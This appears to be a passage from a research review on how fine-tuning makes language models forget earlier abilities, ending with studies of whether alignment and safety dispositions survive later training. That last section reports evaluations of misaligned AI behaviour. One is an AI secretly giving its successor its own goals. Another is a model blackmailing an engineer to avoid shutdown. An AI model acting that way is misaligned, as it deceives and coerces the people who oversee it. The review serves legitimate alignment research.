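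Fine-tuning doesn't change a specialised feature, because it gives the feature no gradient, but it pulls an inconsistent feature back. A model that stores its musical knowledge in specialised features should therefore keep more of it. However, a feature with zero strength on both sides cannot start growing, so post-training can use specialised features only if pretraining has already begun to build them. If a specialised feature needs strength $\beta$ and music makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is $\alpha\beta$, so a small share of music is enough to start building it if $\beta$ is large.

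The formal proof doesn't hold up as written. It assumes that post-training raises each inconsistent feature by more than some amount $c$, and that $\beta < c/2$. The inconsistent feature's post-training strength $\sigma_{post}$ is then more than $2\beta$. But the proof also needs the specialised feature to be the stronger one in the mixture:

$$\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{pre} + \alpha\,\sigma_{post}$$

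The right-hand side is at least $\alpha\sigma_{post}$, which is at least $2\alpha\beta$, so the condition can be met only if some strengths are negative. If the condition is not met, early exposure also builds the inconsistent features, fine-tuning pulls them back in both models, and the predicted difference in forgetting disappears.

The idea can still work if several features contribute to the same task. Suppose music activates both a shared feature and a music-only feature, and their strengths must add up to 1. Web text and chemistry activate only the shared feature, which must have a strength of 0.5 for them. The music-only feature starts at 0.01.

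| After | No early music: shared + music-only | Total | Early music: shared + music-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.50 + 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Post-training on music | 0.98 + 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on chemistry | 0.50 + 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both models are perfect at music after post-training, but only the one with early exposure remains so after training on chemistry. Without early exposure, the model relies almost entirely on the established shared feature for music, and training on chemistry reverses that feature's change. With early exposure, the web text keeps the shared feature at 0.5, so the music-only feature has to supply the rest.

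In this example, the protection comes from learning music alongside text that competes for the shared feature. Learning it early helps only because such text is plentiful in pretraining, so replaying some of that text during post-training should also help. Feng and colleagues found that adding 1 per cent of web text to post-training improved later retention in the smaller model, with or without early exposure, but had little effect in the larger one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped at both sizes.

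Few features in a deep network are isolated enough to be fully protected this way. Feng and colleagues did not look for specialised features inside their language models, so the mechanism in those models is only inferred from the losses.

### Separate circuits from uneven training

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of far simpler models. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, with four worked examples showing which one to copy. In balanced training, the two tasks appeared equally often throughout, while in imbalanced training one task began with 90 per cent of the examples and its share fell gradually to 50 per cent.

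All 100 networks with imbalanced training learned to solve new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 with balanced training. The researchers compared only the successful networks. They replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average:

| Training | Accuracy on copy-first without that part | Accuracy on copy-last without that part |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

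With balanced training, both tasks ran through the same attention block. With imbalanced training, copy-last ran mainly through the layer's feed-forward network. Copying signals between runs confirmed this, although the two routes still partly overlapped.

The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task and keep performing the other, which made up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Networks with balanced training began refusing both tasks, while those with imbalanced training mostly refused only the intended one, whichever task it was. Across other training settings, refusal spread less to the other task in networks with more specialised circuits, including a few that had developed such circuits through balanced training. This suggests that the specialised circuits limited the spread, more than the order of learning itself.

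Learning two tasks together made them interfere in this experiment but protected them in the early-exposure one. However, the early-exposure experiment used a very uneven mixture, with music making up only a few per cent of the pretraining text, and followed it with a stage devoted to music. Both results are compatible with the idea that a new ability does best when it forms next to an established one and still has to coexist with it. How far this applies to models that learn thousands of overlapping skills is unknown.

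### Rare features survive pruning better

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that features a model activates often survived pruning less well than those it activates rarely, the opposite of what a simple frequency rule would predict. Pruning damages a model by setting a fraction of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also takes into account how active each weight's input is.

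One study trained SAEs on three language models before and after pruning and sorted the original features into five groups by firing rate, the share of text on which a feature is active. It counted a feature as surviving if that feature and one from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
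|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% of weights | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group of features to the most frequent. Some of these models were badly broken, but the pattern also appears in Llama after mild Wanda pruning, which hardly hurt its predictions. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share weights with many others, while rare ones depend on more separate weights.

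The SAEs may have produced part of the pattern. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds matched on only 1 to 4 per cent of features. The comparisons across pruning used a single seed, so the paired SAEs probably started from the same random weights. A rare feature gets few updates while an SAE trains, so it could stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs and count as a survivor regardless of how pruning changed the model. Survival was also unrelated to importance, since deleting one of the 100 best-matched features changed a model's output about as much as deleting one of the 100 worst-matched.

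Even if the pattern is real, it may not carry over to fine-tuning. Pruning happens in one step, with no new data or gradients, and these models were not retrained afterwards. Under the usage account, training repairs damage to features in use, so these models had no opportunity for repair. The result is evidence against the idea that frequent use makes a feature robust in itself, but it does not show that a frequent feature would fare badly in fine-tuning that kept using it.

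### Why concentrated fine-tuning is easily reversed

The mixture of data also affects how long a fine-tuned behaviour lasts. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a study from 2026, examines this in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on mixtures with different concentrations, meaning the proportion of fine-tuning data as opposed to pretraining data. They then returned to pretraining data alone and tracked how each step changed the error on the fine-tuning task. For a change in weights $\Delta$,

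$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning error and the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. The first term is the gradient conflict of the interference account, and the second is the curvature term that the first-order formula leaves out. From the bottom of a valley, where the gradient is zero, a step of 0.1 raises the error by 0.05 if the curvature is 10 and by 0.5 if it is 100.

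As concentration rose, the curvature term became more important, and the loss rose more steeply in the direction that the return to pretraining data moved the weights. Concentrated fine-tuning had found a solution that worked only if the weights did not move in that direction. The music example has a similar weakness, since a model that stores its knowledge in the shared feature loses it as soon as training on ordinary text moves that feature back. However, the study used a very small model, and it measured losses without identifying features.

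Studies of other models support parts of this account. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) examines the opposite risk, that fine-tuning damages pretraining abilities, in OLMo 2 7B. Adding pretraining data to the mixture lowered a related measure of sharpness for most tasks. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) approximates forgetting as half the squared distance the weights move, multiplied by the curvature in that direction. Its method steers pretraining toward flatter regions and reduced forgetting by up to 80 per cent in a test with StarCoder, a code dataset.

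Curvature can also steer fine-tuning into the directions an old skill depends on, even when training starts almost at right angles to them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that this happens under certain conditions, and that the movement into those directions initially grows with roughly the square of training time. A check at the start of fine-tuning could therefore miss a conflict that develops later.

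In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) analyse the model's output probabilities and reach a similar conclusion about narrow data. In the simplest form of their theory, the force that pushes a trained behaviour back is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of the words that express it. The sum is 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. Their experiments with more and less varied data were consistent with this. They also found that the model relearned a reversed behaviour faster than it had learned it the first time, so reversal had not erased everything.

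### Repeated use or a separate location

Repeated use might protect a feature by making it so strong that later changes hardly affect it. Alternatively, broad early training might store the feature in weights and directions that later tasks rarely change. The compute-matched test supports the second explanation, because the models had equal practice and differed only in when they had it and what else they were learning at the time. The copying networks give direct evidence that features can be stored in separate locations. Neither the fact-recall studies nor the pruning results support the idea that repetition itself protects a feature, though the pruning results may be weak evidence.

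Strength may still explain why the images learned first and the instructions already familiar to OLMo both survived well. A wide margin would account for this without the features being stored in any special location. Later tasks are also most likely to keep using simple, early features, in which case they survive because they are still in use, not because of how they were learned.

The two explanations may also overlap. When music is scattered through pretraining, the web text between passages disturbs what the model learned from the last one, and training on the next passage repairs it. As this repeats, training favors a representation of music that web text does not disturb. Repetition would then matter because other text competes with the music between repetitions, and a thousand repetitions in a single block would not have the same effect.

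Fine-tuning the music models on music text that calls for different answers would distinguish the explanations better than fine-tuning them on chemistry does, because the new task would need the same features for something else. If early exposure works by location, its advantage should largely vanish, because the new data would reach the music-only features; if it works by strength, some of the advantage should remain. Feng and colleagues list varying the overlap between the old and new data as future work.

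## How the training method, learning rate and spare capacity change what is lost

Developers can seldom change how a model was pretrained, but they can choose how to fine-tune it. Depending on that choice, two models can learn the same new task equally well but lose very different amounts of what they learned in pretraining.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT or RL, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. As RL improved the new skill, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by losing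 old abilities, and in maths even a small gain came with a large loss.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in other models. Its SFT runs used answers written by a larger model, while its RL runs used GRPO, which scores a group of the model's own answers to each question and favours those above the group's average. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

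| Model | Trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
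| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL taught the arithmetic puzzles far better than SFT without reducing performance on other tasks, so its lower forgetting is not simply a result of learning less. SFT did learn to follow instructions better than RL, which may explain part of the difference in forgetting on that task.

### Divergence from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$, an original model $\pi_0$ and a fine-tuned model $\pi$, it is

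$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where the sum covers every possible answer $y$. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. It is large if fine-tuning has made the original model's common answers very unlikely.

Suppose a bilingual model answers a question correctly in English 25 per cent of the time, correctly in French 25 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Two fine-tuned copies are each right 99 per cent of the time. The first still splits its correct answers evenly between the languages, and its divergence from the original is 1.61. The second answers correctly in English 98 per cent of the time and in French 1 per cent, and its divergence is 2.42, so it has moved further from the original even though both copies are equally accurate.

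Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network, which they trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned on the digits alone. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of outputs were equally good. A curve based on the KL divergence on the digits explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, for both SFT and RL. Measures of how far the weights or activations had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71 per cent.

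The most persuasive test used SFT to train the network on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible KL divergence. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. RL is therefore not uniquely able to protect old knowledge, and its advantage seems to come from the solution it reaches.

RL tends to reach a solution close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already gives. In the bilingual example, discarding the wrong answers leaves English and French at 50 per cent each. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution is the closest to the original of all those that are always right. They measure distance the other way round, as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. That distance is 0.69 here, compared with 1.39 for a model that always gives the correct answer in English. They extend the result to a whole RL run under simplifying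 assumptions.

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. To test these differences separately, the researchers tried one method that trains only on the model's own correct answers and another that trains on other models' right and wrong answers. The first caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL, and the second behaved like SFT.

Chen and colleagues agree that using the model's own answers matters, but one of their results complicates Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. They sampled answers from the original model once, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. By that explanation, these answers are the closest target available, yet a small Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When they instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, the Qwen models they tested forgot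 little or nothing. Perhaps a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of answers memorises them and drifts away from the distribution they came from.

KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. The same small Llama model diverged more after SFT on another model's answers than after SFT on its own (48.4 against 39.3), but it lost fewer points (28.9 against 34.6).

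Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a larger KL divergence on the new task damages old knowledge. Interference is the obvious candidate, since moving further from the original model requires larger changes to shared weights. But the damage also depends on how much the old and new inputs overlap, which KL divergence on the new task does not measure. This could explain why it predicts forgetting better in some settings than in others.

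Fine-tuning may make some old behaviour inaccessible without erasing it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise. If every training example shows the new behaviour, SFT drives $\beta$ to zero, even though the old component is intact. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples are replayed old ones, $\beta$ settles at exactly $\lambda$. In this theory, RL keeps the old behaviour because the RL target explicitly includes it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) therefore cautions that comparisons between SFT and RL depend on the target as well as the training objective.

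During RL, a model can still forget what it has just learned. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* tested this by saving successful answers from RL runs and using them for SFT twice, once in their original order and once shuffled. It measured loss as the drop from the model's best accuracy on each question during training to its accuracy at the end. The original order led to larger losses in all six settings. For a Llama model learning to code, the average loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

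According to the usage account, this happens because GRPO stops maintaining a skill once the model has mastered it. GRPO learns from differences between the scores in a group of answers to the same question, so a question that the model always gets right produces no learning signal until the model starts to fail again.

### Old circuits under SFT and RL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the two methods inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. They looked for the attention heads that determine the model's answers to chemistry questions. For each question they made an altered version, for example with a different molecule, and mixed activations from the two:

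$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

The mask value $m_h$ lies between 0 and 1 for each head $h$. The researchers adjusted these values to make the model give the altered question's answer while keeping their total small. A head therefore ends up with a high value only if it carries information that decides the answer. They call a head vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta$$

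for a chosen margin $\delta$, meaning that the head matters less after SFT than after RL. The measure is purely comparative, so it misses heads that both methods damage equally.

The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of all those in the model. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 per cent of the original ones, only slightly more than the 46 per cent or so that a random set of the same size would include. The RL model's circuit had about 296 heads and included 68 per cent, compared with about 51 per cent for a random set. It would also help to know how closely two masks agree when fitted separately to the unchanged model.

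RL preserved old abilities better in this experiment, although the RL-trained model's outputs diverged further from the original model's. This shows that a model's outputs on old tasks can change considerably without getting worse. The result does not directly contradict the law proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues, because that law concerns divergence on the new task, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old benchmarks.

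The word "preserved" may be misleading for the circuits, because the researchers describe their RL model as a continuation of the SFT model. If it is, RL must have brought back heads that SFT had dropped from the circuit, which fits the access account. In the runs they followed over time, the RL model's overlap with the original circuit rose from 69.8 to 72.5 per cent between the first and second passes through the data, while the SFT model's fell from 63.5 to 59.0 per cent.

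Under both methods, how much the original model needed a head had almost no correlation with how much the head's mask value changed. This gives little support to a simple explanation based on usage. But the study covers only the attention heads of one model. It also maps only the circuit for the subject being trained, so it cannot show what happened to the circuits behind the abilities that declined.

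### Large steps and long pretraining

Even within SFT, the learning rate changes how much a model forgets. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at several learning rates. Among models that fitted the training data equally well, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and the main directions of their activations had rotated further from the original directions.

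When single training steps were made longer, the rotation grew in proportion, but each increase in length reduced the error by less. Suppose a step of length $\alpha$ rotates the representation by $\alpha$ degrees and lowers the error by $\alpha - 0.2\alpha^2$. One step of length 1 lowers the error by 0.8, while two steps of length 0.5 lower it by a total of about 0.9 for the same rotation. A model that takes larger steps therefore rotates further to learn the same amount. Noise adds to the difference, because its effects grow faster with the learning rate than those of a steady gradient.

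Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer network with 100 possible features. Pretraining and fine-tuning needed partly different sets of these features, and there was so little fine-tuning data that many solutions fit it. With a large learning rate, the network lost many of the pretrained features that the new task did not need, while with a small one it fit the new data just as well and stayed closer to its old features. Whether a feature survives therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on whether the new task needs it.

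Longer pretraining can also make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

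Their theory starts from the linear network behind the growth equation, which learns strong features before weak ones. They add random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to the weights as a stand-in for later training. In a network with $d$ inputs, having learned a feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the error after the noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

The first term is the extra error from noise passing through the feature, and the second is the benefit of knowing the feature. If $2d\gamma^2 = 0.1$, a feature of strength 1 brings a benefit of 1 and an extra error of 0.1. A feature of strength 0.05 brings a benefit of 0.0025 and an extra error of 0.005, so the network would do better without it. In this theory, prolonged pretraining keeps adding weak features that later changes make harmful.

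Rofin and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the learning rate instead. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which lets a model settle at weights where small changes raise the error steeply. SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, is a useful test because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then dropped. Its sensitivity to weight changes was flat until the drop and then rose sharply, as did its forgetting after fine-tuning. A gradual accumulation of features would not explain such a sudden change.

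The amount of text may still matter. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and those trained on more text were more fragile. But longer runs also include more steps at low learning rates, so these results don't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more low-rate steps.

### When the model is full

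A small model trained for a very long time may also run out of capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) with models of 6 million weights. They first trained models to convergence on different mixtures of English and Spanish. Models trained on a higher share of Spanish did better in Spanish and worse in English. The results trace a frontier of the best combinations of English and Spanish performance that a model of that size can achieve.

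They then fine-tuned two models on Spanish while penalising changes to their original predictions. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, and it improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, about 100 billion in all, and it improved in Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English. The strength of the penalty determined how well this second model did in each language.

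Earlier estimates put the storage capacity of such models at 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most 3 megabytes for 6 million weights. A model far from the frontier could be better at both languages with different weights, but once it is on the frontier, any improvement in Spanish must make its English worse. The pentagon of features roughly illustrates this, since adding a sixth feature and spacing all six evenly would reduce the capacity of each from 0.4 to 0.33.

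This limits the access account, because a full model cannot store new material and keep everything it knew. It also changes the interference account. When a model has spare room, overwriting depends on the path training takes, so a better method can avoid it, but no method can avoid it in a full model. However, Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and the length of pretraining rather than measuring stored information directly. Some of the fragility of their long-trained models could come from the sensitivity that Rofin and colleagues describe.

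Where there is room, replay works well, and the model can supply the old material itself. A language model learns to imitate its training text, so Marek and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model generate samples. They then trained on

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

with the divergence measured on those samples. In usage terms, the samples keep the old features active and give them gradients that repair any damage. For a model with 205 million weights learning from maths text, generated samples prevented forgetting about as well as real pretraining text.

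The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data are not public. Given only a start-of-text marker, the model generated passages resembling research abstracts, stories and computer code. Marek and colleagues used these passages while teaching the model Verilog, a hardware description language, and almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three general benchmarks. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but ordinary next-word training on that text made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second set of new material.

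Replay also let the model learn quickly at a high learning rate while forgetting little. Without replay, lower rates reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more steps to reach the same Spanish performance. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that replay significantly reduces forgetting, as does introducing the target data early. Apart from the Verilog test, most of Marek and colleagues' models had at most 46 million weights.

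### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Experiments on forgetting often teach a model one narrow task after another, but developers usually fine-tune on broader data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) used about 100 sets of questions to compare nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from.

They tracked each question separately, because an average can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 76 afterwards. It may have lost 14 and gained 10, although the average fell by only 4 points. On multiple-choice tests, some of the 14 may have been lucky guesses in the first place. With $k$ options per question, accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, and a share $F$ of questions that went from right to wrong, the corrected measure is

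$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

A model that guesses among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong, so a third of the early error rate estimates the share of early answers that were lucky guesses. The correction multiplies this share by the chance of getting such a question wrong later. In the example, it is $(0.2/3)\times 0.24 = 0.016$, which reduces forgetting from 14 to 12.4 per cent.

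The formula assumes that a model either answers a question correctly every time or picks among the options with equal probability. It can overstate forgetting when a model falls between these two cases. For example, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly each time will go from right to wrong in a quarter of paired tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

Even so, Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than earlier studies of sequential training had suggested. Most kinds of post-training caused moderate forgetting, which they define as 10 to 20 per cent, or less. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in maths improved. Reasoning training on base models led to similar losses and larger gains. Forgetting was usually lower in larger models, which is consistent with the capacity argument.

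Breadth of data may be part of the reason. Models trained heavily on code reasoning alone showed consistently high forgetting, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a wider mixture, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting. The researchers did not separate SFT from RL because the two looked similar in their data. That similarity suggests that the choice between SFT and RL need not be the main influence on forgetting in practice, but it does not overturn the controlled comparisons, because the released models differed in many other ways.

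Some of the measured loss came from answers in the wrong format. Some code models put their answers inside Python programs, and others replied with a number when the test required an option's letter. These models may have kept the knowledge, as the access account predicts.

Blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones worked for Abro and Tahir, but it did not reliably help when Harmon and colleagues tried it on three released models. Two got worse even with a small share of the original weights, and the third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned weights had moved further from the original ones than in the cases where blending works.

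## Whether learned values and safety behaviour survive later training

Developers would like to keep most of the abilities that fine-tuning damages, but they want to keep only some of a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways. A model that refuses dangerous requests should still refuse them after a customer fine-tunes it on accounting questions. But if pretraining has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its developer wants later training to remove that tendency, and needs to know whether it is gone or has only stopped showing.

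### Writing about AI in the pretraining text

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, including accounts of AI systems that turn on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing shapes a model's behaviour. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, lectures and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. These invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one version's documents, the AI acts as its developers and users would want, which researchers call aligned behaviour, while in the other's it does the opposite.

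To score the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly giving it the model's own. They asked each question in eight formats, half of them with the options swapped. The invented documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, and the other 1,503 had no matching documents.

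All four versions then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on about two million conversations followed by DPO. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last two columns differ in how the prompt described the model.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, as "an AI assistant" | After, as "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
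|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AIs | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The documents about aligned AIs lowered the rate by 36 percentage points before post-training and by 22 to 29 points afterwards, depending on the prompt, so roughly three-fifths to four-fifths of the effect survived. Before post-training, they also lowered the rate on questions with no matching documents, from 40 to 6 per cent.

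These dispositions may have persisted partly because post-training seldom addressed them. Its safety examples dealt mainly with people misusing a model, while the questions dealt with deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Tice and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why the last version became slightly more misaligned after post-training. The mismatch also means the experiment did not test whether the dispositions could survive training that opposed them.

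The documents about misaligned AIs made the model worse at first, but after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the version trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a model that represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it. When the researchers added these documents only in the final 1 per cent of pretraining, the misaligned rate rose to 74 per cent and was still 48 per cent after post-training. Documents about aligned AIs added at the same point cut the rate to 1 per cent, but it rose to 14 per cent after post-training. Late documents therefore changed the model's behaviour more but lost more of their effect, much as music text did when models saw it only after pretraining.

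Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 730 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels and did not return to their pretraining levels.

### Reasoning training and realistic tasks

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs and another on 340 million about misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage, called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. All three copies then learned to reason about maths, code and other problems through SFT and RL, with no safety training.

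The effect was smaller on tests that were less like the documents. On the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three chose the aligned option much more often. On five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored about the same. The aligned-AI copy did better in a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-AI copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third copy on all seven tests, so training on documents about alignment at all may have mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. On agent tasks, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model cheats, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

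The closest comparison in the earlier work is the late-documents experiment, which used about 500 million tokens of invented text. After SFT and DPO, the copies trained on text about aligned AIs and those trained on text about misaligned AIs were still 33 points apart. Both studies found an effect on questions that resemble the documents, and in both it was smaller after post-training, but they differ on how much remained. The difference could be due to the reasoning training, the stronger model or OpenAI's model reasoning before it answered. The studies can't be compared on agent tasks, because Tice and colleagues considered their models too weak to test on them.

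Training on different documents had a more lasting effect in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The study used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through RL.

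However, Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded success at maths, coding and reasoning. On the usage account, this matters because Anthropic's RL kept using the disposition and could repair damage to it, while OpenAI's may have given it little or no gradient. The documents and models also differed, so the two studies are only weak evidence for this explanation.

### When two motives fit the same examples

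Midtraining can also work indirectly, by changing what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily such an effect breaks. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice later differed from the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

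In a second run, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Yet its answers in conversation still described the rules correctly, and they favoured the rules over profit about as often as the first model's answers did.

The second model never went through a stage at which it reliably followed the charter, so the result does not show fine-tuning breaking an established habit. In other respects it looks like the access account applied to values, with the knowledge intact and its link to action changed. Both models started from the same midtrained model, and the 8,028 ambiguous examples were consistent with either motive. Only the other 164 examples gave evidence about which motive to follow, so they had far more influence than their 2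 per cent share suggests. The result shows that midtraining had favoured one motive only slightly, and that a little direct evidence could reverse the outcome.

Changing the training method had a similar effect. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers used SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when they used RL without reasoning. When they let the model reason, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They ran most conditions only once.

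### Does safety behaviour erode like any other skill?

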